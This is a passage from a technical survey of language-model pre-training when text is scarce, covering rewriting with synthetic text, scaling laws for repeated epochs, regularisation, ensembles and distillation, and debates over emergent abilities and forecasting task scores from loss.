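A single round of synthetic text can help a lot when mixed with web text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Text rephrased by a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text rephrased by one with 8 billion.

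This does not independently confirm the rewriting results in the first table, because the teams overlap and used the same rewriter. The speed-up also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes it. Reading a source token and writing a new one takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, while training on the new token takes 6 per parameter of the trained model. If the two models are the same size, rewriting adds 67% to the compute needed to train on that token. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a 22-billion-parameter trained model, it adds only 5%.

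Partly for this reason, the best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. Roberts and colleagues predicted the 32% share from runs with at most a thirty-third of the compute, then tested it by training a model with 22 billion parameters. Its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast and lower than with shares of 0%, 50% or 100%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also found that larger models benefit from more synthetic text. With about a trillion training tokens, the best share was 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, although 25% was the highest share tested on the larger model. Kang and colleagues found instead that larger models tended to tolerate less synthetic text, so the trend may depend on the type of rewriting and on how researchers count the compute it uses.

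### How much of the gain comes from the rewriter

A rewriter has usually been trained on far more text than the model it supplies. The rewriter for the 22-billion-parameter model had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of code. Roberts and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte of text with rewrites and 1.061 without. Much of this gain came from a few sources. Loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694 on a collection of program code, but only from 0.726 to 0.716 on one set of Wikipedia text, and it did not improve on one set of ordinary web pages. The rewrites seem to have passed on some of the rewriter's own training data, giving the model indirect access to more human text. The model still scored better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with a tenth of the compute, so the rewriter's ability did not strictly limit the model's.

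Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much rewriting helps when training text is scarce. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, starting from 200 million tokens of web text, and judged the results mainly by the loss on the original kind of web text. The rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, was much more capable than the model they trained. Rephrasing every document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the gains had nearly stopped by then. Inserting generated explanations into each document, to link each part to the next, raised the figure to 1.80. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) puts current practice at 1 to 10 rephrasings per document.

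The experiment most relevant to a future without fresh text gives the rewriter little outside help. Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens and used them to train a rewriter the same size as the final model. The only outside help was 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, which were used to teach the rewriter its task. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, some mix with rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as compute grew eightfold. Rewriting can therefore get more out of a fixed stock of text, at least when the stock is small.

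SYNTH replaces web text altogether with synthetic text built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026), by the dataset's developers, reports that small models kept improving well past 20 tokens per parameter, and that the developers' models scored higher on factual accuracy than others of their size despite training on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. But one of these models declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside the source articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Synthetic text may teach chosen skills and facts efficiently without matching the web's coverage.

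It is also unclear which part of the scaling law changes when text is rewritten. Roberts and colleagues let only the floor vary with the share of rewrites and still predicted the larger runs well, whereas Ardalani and colleagues let every part vary. The best mix keeps the same absolute advantage at any scale if only the floor changes, but its advantage eventually shrinks along with the reducible loss if the coefficients and exponents change instead. These two cases are hard to distinguish over a 33-fold range of compute, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 900 times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

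## Experiments that train repeatedly on a fixed stock of text

A developer who runs short of text can also train on the same text more than once. The Chinchilla formula is little help in planning this, because it treats repeated tokens as if they were new. Researchers have therefore trained models for many epochs on small, fixed stocks of text to measure how much repeated tokens help and when they start to do harm.

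### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They kept the form of the Chinchilla formula but replaced the token count D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The formula assumes that each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and R\* sets that fraction. The fitted R\* was 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

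Four epochs mean three repeats, which gives

D′ = U + 15.39U × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = U + 15.39U × 0.177 = 3.73U

For 40 epochs, the bracketed term is 0.921 and D′ is 15.2U. The last column below uses the paper's data exponent of 0.353 to compare the data term of the loss with its value if every token had been new.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Data term, compared with all-new text |
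|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U | 2.5% higher |
| 16 | 16U | 10.6U | 16% higher |
| 40 | 40U | 15.2U | 41% higher |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4U | – |

Four passes are therefore nearly as good as four times as much text, but the 40th pass adds only 8% of what a new stock of the same size would add. In the largest direct comparison, which agrees with the first row, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could make up half of the training data without lowering scores on language tasks. They expect that doubling a stock of text by adding code, then training for four passes over the mixture, would work about as well as having eight times as much text.

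This curve has the same shape as Yan and colleagues' result for linear models, but their ceiling rises with the size of the stock, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one constant for all sizes. The first few passes help nearly as much as new text, which is harder to reconcile with the skill and language-statistics theories because they rely on new examples.

### When another pass does harm

In this formula, extra passes over the same text can stop reducing the loss but never increase it. In practice, a model that trains on the same text for long enough overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise the text and its loss on other text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues observed overfitting, for example in runs of 44 epochs, but when they fitted the formula they excluded the overfitted runs they could identify. They expected that suitable changes to training could prevent overfitting.

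Lovelace and colleagues put overfitting into the formula instead. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as much as new ones, as the Chinchilla formula does, and the last term is a separate penalty for repetition. The penalty is proportional to N/U because a large model can memorise more and a small stock is easier to memorise. With one new constant, P, this law explained 95% of the variation in loss among runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for Muennighoff's formula refitted to the same runs.

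The damage from repetition grew faster than linearly. In a more flexible version of the law, with four constants for the penalty, the damage grew as R^1.675, so doubling the repeats more than tripled the damage. The fitted values give the following for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Data term | Repetition penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
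| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight epochs are better than four, but sixteen are worse than either.

The rate at which damage grows seems to vary between experiments. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to Muennighoff's runs, the exponent on repeats was only 1.04, and P in the simple version was about an eighth as large. Replacing ordinary web text with a heavily filtered educational subset changed P by just 5%. Tolerance for repetition therefore appears to depend more on how a developer trains than on how clean the text is, although these experiments compared only a few datasets.

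### Larger models or more epochs

With a fixed stock of text and a fixed compute budget, doubling the model size halves the number of epochs. The three formulas predict different optimal model sizes, so Lovelace and colleagues trained a model of each size. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
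| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The winning model was about twice as large as any that Lovelace and colleagues had used to fit their law, so this was a fairly demanding test. With half the compute, their law still beat Muennighoff's, but only by about 0.01.

The penalty grows as the 1.675 power of the number of repeats but only as the 1.345 power of the model size. Training a larger model for fewer epochs therefore reduces the penalty, which is why larger models do better.

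Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more epochs. Their full formula discounts both repeated tokens and parameters beyond the number that suits the stock of text, and in their fit the excess parameters lost value faster. Lovelace and colleagues traced this result to the formula's Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's runs instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount on excess parameters practically disappeared, and Muennighoff's formula favoured larger models too. So this advice changed because of a fitting problem, not because the supply of text or compute had changed.

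One result still suggests the opposite. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The model that followed their advice had 27% fewer parameters than the one that followed the Chinchilla formula, but it had a lower loss. The refit doesn't explain this, and the test used more than 400 times as much compute as the runs in the table above.

Part of the disagreement may also come from which loss researchers measure. Lovelace and colleagues used the loss at the end of training. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, used the lowest loss at any point in the run, since a developer can stop training once the loss begins to rise. Their overfitting term depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of epochs. As text becomes more expensive, the best plan under their law uses less unique text and more epochs. The law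 had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, which covered image classification and physics simulation as well as language.

### Dropout, weight decay and the return of strong regularisation

All these laws take the training recipe as given, but the recipe has a large effect on overfitting. Techniques that discourage memorisation are called regularisation. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the model can't rely on one combination of them to recall an example. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so only parameters that the data keep reinforcing stay large.

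Dropout was a standard technique when datasets were small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* lists dropout, weight decay and averaging several models among the methods behind the best results on the Penn Treebank, a benchmark with about a million words of training text. A model that sees each web page only once has little chance to memorise it, and developers of large language models generally trained without dropout. They kept weight decay, but often at a value of 0.1 copied from the GPT-3 recipe.

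Lovelace and colleagues compared the standard weight decay with a value ten times larger. In single-epoch training, the stronger weight decay gave a worse loss at every compute budget. With repeated text, it cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. For a stock of 250 million tokens, the harm and the benefit balanced at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP, the best plan reached a loss of 3.01 with the stronger weight decay and 3.14 with the standard value.

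A single experiment found that strong weight decay worsens results when text is plentiful and improves them when it is scarce. The best value also depends on how scarce the text is. With 100 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 became better than 0.5 at about 10^18 FLOP, but with 400 million this took more than ten times as much compute.

Stronger regularisation also changes the recommended model size. For 250 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the optimum under Lovelace's law was 3 billion parameters and two epochs with standard weight decay, but 1 billion parameters and six epochs with strong weight decay. Muennighoff's formula, in which repetition never does harm, explained 95% of the variation among runs with strong weight decay and repeated text, up from 58%. Whether extra epochs do harm or merely stop helping therefore depends a lot on weight decay, which developers can choose.

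### How far one model can go

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford team tested how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard weight decay, the loss eventually rose as they increased either the number of epochs or the model size. Even when they tuned the number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

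They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for every size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the standard value. At the team's learning rate for those models, this shrinks each parameter by up to 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. The loss now fell steadily with size, close to

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The model-size exponent is about three times the Chinchilla value, so each doubling of the model halves the remaining size term instead of cutting it by 21%. But little of that term is left. At 1.4 billion parameters it is already down to about 0.04, and a larger model trained on the same text could gain no more than that.

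The exponent therefore depends on the training conditions, which fits poorly with the theory of fixed exponents. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Stanford fit uses only four model sizes, all with freshly tuned settings and far more parameters than the Chinchilla rule prescribes for so little text.

This result also qualifies Bryant and Liu's law, under which the best achievable loss on any fixed stock of text gets worse beyond some model size. They fitted their law to one training recipe at a time. The Stanford team tuned regularisation for each model size and found no such turning point up to 140 times the Chinchilla model size.

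### Ensembles and distillation

The team got below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size, by averaging the predictions of several models. The models in each ensemble shared the same design but had different random starting values and saw the text in a different order. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the limit. A possible explanation, which the paper takes from earlier theoretical work, is that the data contain several alternative clues to the right answer and each model tends to learn only some of them. In line with this, large ensembles worked best when their members overfitted a little, with about twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a model used alone.

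The table shows the results for 200 million tokens. The data saving is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. That recipe already included repetition, with the number of epochs and model size tuned.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving at that loss | Data saving of the best trained model or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
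| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The 5.17× figure comes from two extrapolations, first to an unlimited number of ensemble members and then to members of unlimited size. The 3.75× figure comes from an ensemble the team trained, with five members of 1.4 billion parameters each.

The team repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted data exponents for the three recipes were all between 0.23 and 0.24, which suggests that regularisation and ensembling mainly change the coefficient. The team therefore expects the savings to persist at larger scales. But each fit has three free constants and only four points, so it is weak evidence about stocks of text thousands of times larger.

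An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member, which would be a serious drawback in a product. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a trained one, avoids most of this extra compute. The team had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a single model of the same size as each member on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the usual way. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss, so the extra compute is needed mostly for training.

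Distillation helped even when the teacher was the same size as the student. A student with 300 million parameters that learned from such a teacher and from the original text matched the estimated limit for a single model trained without distillation. This fits the earlier evidence that synthetic text need not cause collapse when developers keep the original text.

The team also tried to improve an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, with mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The paper counts this as a 17.5× data saving. That figure is generous, because the model trained on the full set used the original settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger weight decay didn't help in this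 experiment.

### The Slowrun

The research company Q Labs turned the same problem into an open contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, had matched the performance a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach, about 10 times as much data.

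In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised this to 12.9× in June 2026. Training each member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, so they took many members from a few long runs. The learning rate rose and fell every two epochs, and they saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high rate moved the model away from its previous solution, which made the copies different enough to be worth combining. They also trained each new copy to match the predictions of the one before it, and used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the final average.

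This method needed about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble that used 256, and the loss was still falling slowly at 960 epochs. Savings averaged 16× on three benchmarks, somewhat more than the savings measured on loss, so the gains extend beyond next-token prediction.

Training for 960 epochs on 100 million tokens means processing 96 billion tokens, which takes about 10^21 FLOP for a model of this size. That is 74 times the compute needed to train the same model once on 12.9 times as much text. The Slowrun figures aren't directly comparable with the Stanford team's 5.17×, since each saving is relative to a different baseline.

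### Diffusion models and random masking

Another proposal for training on scarce text is to change what the model learns to predict. Unlike an ordinary (autoregressive) language model, a masked diffusion model learns to fill in a random share of a passage's tokens using the text on both sides. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a different prediction task.

Earlier studies found that diffusion models did better than autoregressive ones when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues noticed that these studies used the standard weight decay of 0.1 for both, and repeated the comparisons with strong weight decay. The table shows the losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

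| Model | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

When Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay, diffusion lost its advantage over autoregressive models. Its measured loss was 0.06 higher, but this does not show that diffusion is worse, because researchers can only calculate an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, and the weight decay had been tuned for autoregressive models and reused for diffusion. Results were similar at two other model sizes. Most of the reported advantage seems to have come from training autoregressive models with settings meant for plentiful text.

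Random masking slightly reduced loss even in models trained with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. The loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that this improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, for stocks of 200 to 400 million tokens. Smaller models gained less, as one would expect if masking works by preventing memorisation.

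### The distance to frontier scale

The experiments with the largest savings used the least text. The Stanford team's largest stock was 1.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 20,000 times as many. The Slowrun stock is even smaller. Muennighoff and colleagues came closest to frontier scale, but their largest runs used standard regularisation and about a thousandth of V4-Pro's compute.

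Lovelace and colleagues caution that their fitted exponents may not hold at frontier scale, where two versions of their law give very different predictions. For a model with a trillion parameters trained for four epochs on 20 trillion unique tokens, their constants imply that the three extra epochs would lower the data term by about 0.005. Under the simple version of the law, the penalty for repetition is 0.003, so repeating the text would help slightly. Under the four-constant version, which fits the small runs better, the penalty is 0.12, and repeating would do serious harm.

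Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, offers a rough check. The simple version predicts a loss penalty of 0.014, and the four-constant version predicts 0.039. The measured penalty was 0.5%, or about 0.01 on a loss of roughly 2.2. This favours the simple version and the more hopeful forecast, although the two teams used different text and training settings.

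Even if a one-off data saving of 5.17× held at any scale, it would only postpone a shortage. If the need for tokens keeps growing 2.2× a year, the saving would cover about two years of growth. This estimate also leaves out the compute an ensemble needs, which the developer could not use for a larger model.

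## Tests of emergent abilities and of forecasts from loss to task scores

The experiments on filtered, rewritten and repeated text mostly measured loss, but users care about which tasks a model can do. If task scores rose as smoothly as loss falls, a developer could forecast both from small models. But Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that extrapolating smaller models' scores could not have predicted emergent abilities, which only larger models have. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count 137 such abilities in Wei's list.

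One test of emergent abilities is Word in Context, which tests word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

### All-or-nothing scoring

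Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed such jumps to metrics like exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its average exact-match score is p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a 20-token answer:

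| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a 0.80 chance of getting each token right would score zero on more than half of 50-question tests, so it would often seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

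They tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, exact-match scores jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics.

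The formula also applies to an example from Berti and colleagues, in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If a model has to get three digits right independently, these scores correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The second gain is still the larger one, but it spans a thirteenfold increase in model size, while the first spans a doubling.

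Errors can accumulate over steps of reasoning in the same way. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted the scores of 19 models on a Korean reasoning benchmark against training compute, and found that they stayed near zero and then rose suddenly. The last step in one part of the benchmark is a simple division, which hardly seems like a new ability, so the paper attributes the pattern to errors accumulating over the earlier steps. The rise came from a model with 32 billion parameters to one with 14 billion that had trained on three times as many tokens, so parameter count alone would not have predicted it.

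Berti and colleagues doubt that a smoother metric settles whether abilities emerge suddenly. Counting wrong tokens can make a model look nearly competent when its answer is far off. If it adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also note that scores on a few tasks in Wei's paper, such as an arithmetic test and French-to-English translation, jumped even with partial credit. And they think Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold for what counts as a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on the measure used in the BIG-Bench analysis, where the cutoff was 100.

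### A threshold in the loss

Jumps also occur on multiple-choice exams, where exact match over many tokens can't be the cause because the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to the metric giving a model full credit when the correct option becomes its most likely one, even if that option's probability has barely changed. They rescored some of the LaMDA models' results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

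In reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports repeated tests of three models during training. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems), all three models stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2.

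On the two exams, the Brier score did improve before the loss reached the threshold, but this did not mean that the models were learning the answers. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options gets a Brier score of 0.75 whichever option is correct, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that guesses with more confidence does worse on average, and can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. The models got below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold. It can therefore be hard to tell from a smooth curve on a continuous metric when a model begins to learn the task.

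The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how the model size needed to reach a loss of 2.2 depends on the supply of text:

| Unique training tokens | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 1.5 billion |
| 100 billion | 7 billion |
| 40 billion | 30 billion |
| 10 billion | No size is enough |

Below about 16 billion tokens, the data term alone keeps the loss above 2.2. Repeating the text with strong regularisation would lower that minimum. The sizes are only illustrative, because loss depends on the text and the tokeniser. A loss of 2.2 on the English and Chinese mixture is not equivalent to 2.2 on Chinchilla's data.

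For the same reason, the threshold may not carry over to a new kind of training text. The experiment kept the text, the tokens and the architecture fixed. Filtering out mathematics might barely change the average loss but still prevent a model from learning to solve the school problems.

### Random seeds and the share of relevant text

Published scaling curves usually show one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. Every run starts from random parameter values and uses its training text in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

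Zhao and colleagues began with small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size with 200 random seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had largely failed. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where it rose sharply. They take this jump to mark the minimum capacity for the task, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

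Suppose the chance of learning a task is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 32% chance that only the medium and large models learn the task, and the same chance that only the large one does. There is also a 20% chance that some model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Each model's jump in ability is real, but the size at which it appears depends largely on chance.

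Because training hundreds of language models from scratch would have been too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Exam accuracy across 80 seeds |
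|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | Near 0% for one group, 25% or more for the other |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more for all |

Chance on this exam is 25%. A score near 0% means the model did not answer in the required format, so these runs mainly measured whether it learned to give a valid answer rather than whether it knew the right one. The two groups at 10% were also distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. Loss on the training text showed no such grouping.

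A model three times as large reached about 25% or more with every seed on the 10% mixture. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size, but they also trained it for five epochs instead of two, so part of the difference may come from the extra training.

The model size at which an ability appears therefore depends partly on the training data. When the share of relevant text fell from 10% to 5%, a model of the same size that had learned the format with some seeds failed with most of them. Filtering, rewriting or a shortage of one kind of text could shift thresholds in the same way, and adding relevant text could give smaller models the abilities. Wei and colleagues noted earlier that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. They suggested that better training data might be one reason, though the architectures also differed.

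Berti and colleagues describe a related experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a threshold share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. The threshold was also visible in the loss. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever lowers the overall loss most. If so, repeating a small stock of specialist text may not help unless the developer also raises its share of the training mixture.

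Training on more relevant text does not always give reliable results. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" They also added sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these favoured the correct rule, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. But even when all of them did, some seeds still produced a model that used the wrong rule.

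### Attention patterns in Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced several sudden gains in ability to attention heads. A transformer has many of these heads, and each determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Pythia's developers had saved copies of the models throughout training.

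In one test, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict the next number. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this by the end of training, but smaller models never learned it with some random seeds. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs of the same size.

Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. Some heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on useful positions. For example, one had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to find the item to copy. When the team transferred the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads to the earlier checkpoint, it gained most of the ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed only those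 patterns. Similar transfers worked on three other tasks.

These results support the theory that models learn skills separately and suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. They also fit Zhao's finding that size changes the odds of success. But the tasks were very simple, and most of the saved copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so a gain that looks instantaneous could have taken several hundred steps.

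Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial sequences, where the researchers knew which earlier tokens mattered. Learning was slower and more abrupt when the relevant tokens were harder to find, for example in a longer context. A model learned one task smoothly and almost immediately when given a hint about where those tokens were. More attention heads also made learning more efficient, and a different architecture learned the right pattern on the same task about ten times faster than a transformer. The timing of a jump therefore depends on the model's design as well as its size and training text.

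### Thousands of leaderboard models

If abilities appeared suddenly at a particular size, scores across many models might rise in steps. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, looked for such steps in 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face. They fitted smooth curves relating scores on six benchmarks to parameter count, adjusting for architecture. According to Berti and colleagues, a later version of the analysis added 4,569 models and six harder benchmarks.

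None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores generally rose gradually up to about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and became less predictable beyond that. They declined on three of the harder benchmarks.

This is good evidence against a universal size at which every model gains a given ability, but weak evidence against jumps within a single model family. If each family jumps at a different size, the average over many families will still rise gradually. Parameter count is also a poor measure of scale across different families. The 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA release could outscore GPT-3 on MMLU, although GPT-3 had 13 times as many parameters.

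The 1,186 models are not independent either. Over half used the Llama architecture, and 63% were fine-tuned, meaning they were existing models that had been trained further. A fifth of the models had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters. Even in this dataset, Sun and colleagues found that MMLU scores began to rise only at about 1.3 billion parameters, which looks more like a threshold than one would expect from their overall conclusion.

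### How often loss predicts a task score

Sudden jumps are only one way in which a forecast can fail. Researchers who forecast task scores often train small models, measure their loss on a fixed set of validation text, and fit a curve such as

y = a·e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. They then estimate the loss of a larger model from a scaling law and read its score off the curve.

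In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues that had used this method. Only 18 (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for the models in the study. But the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so developers can't assume that scores on a familiar benchmark will be predictable.

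The choice of validation text can also change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of mostly web text. They used HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and CoQA, which asks questions as part of a conversation.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 web text | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference at equal loss | C4 looks better |
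| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models with the same task scores, and differ only in each model's horizontal position on the chart. RedPajama includes a lot of code, which probably lowers its models' loss on code without helping much on these tasks.

The experimental setup can also affect the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both teams had used, and showed three where the trend differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while Magnusson's followed a clean curve. The teams used different architectures and question formats, and Gadre's version had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's scores showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Gadre's results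 covered a wider range of losses and did show a trend.

### Forecasts that work

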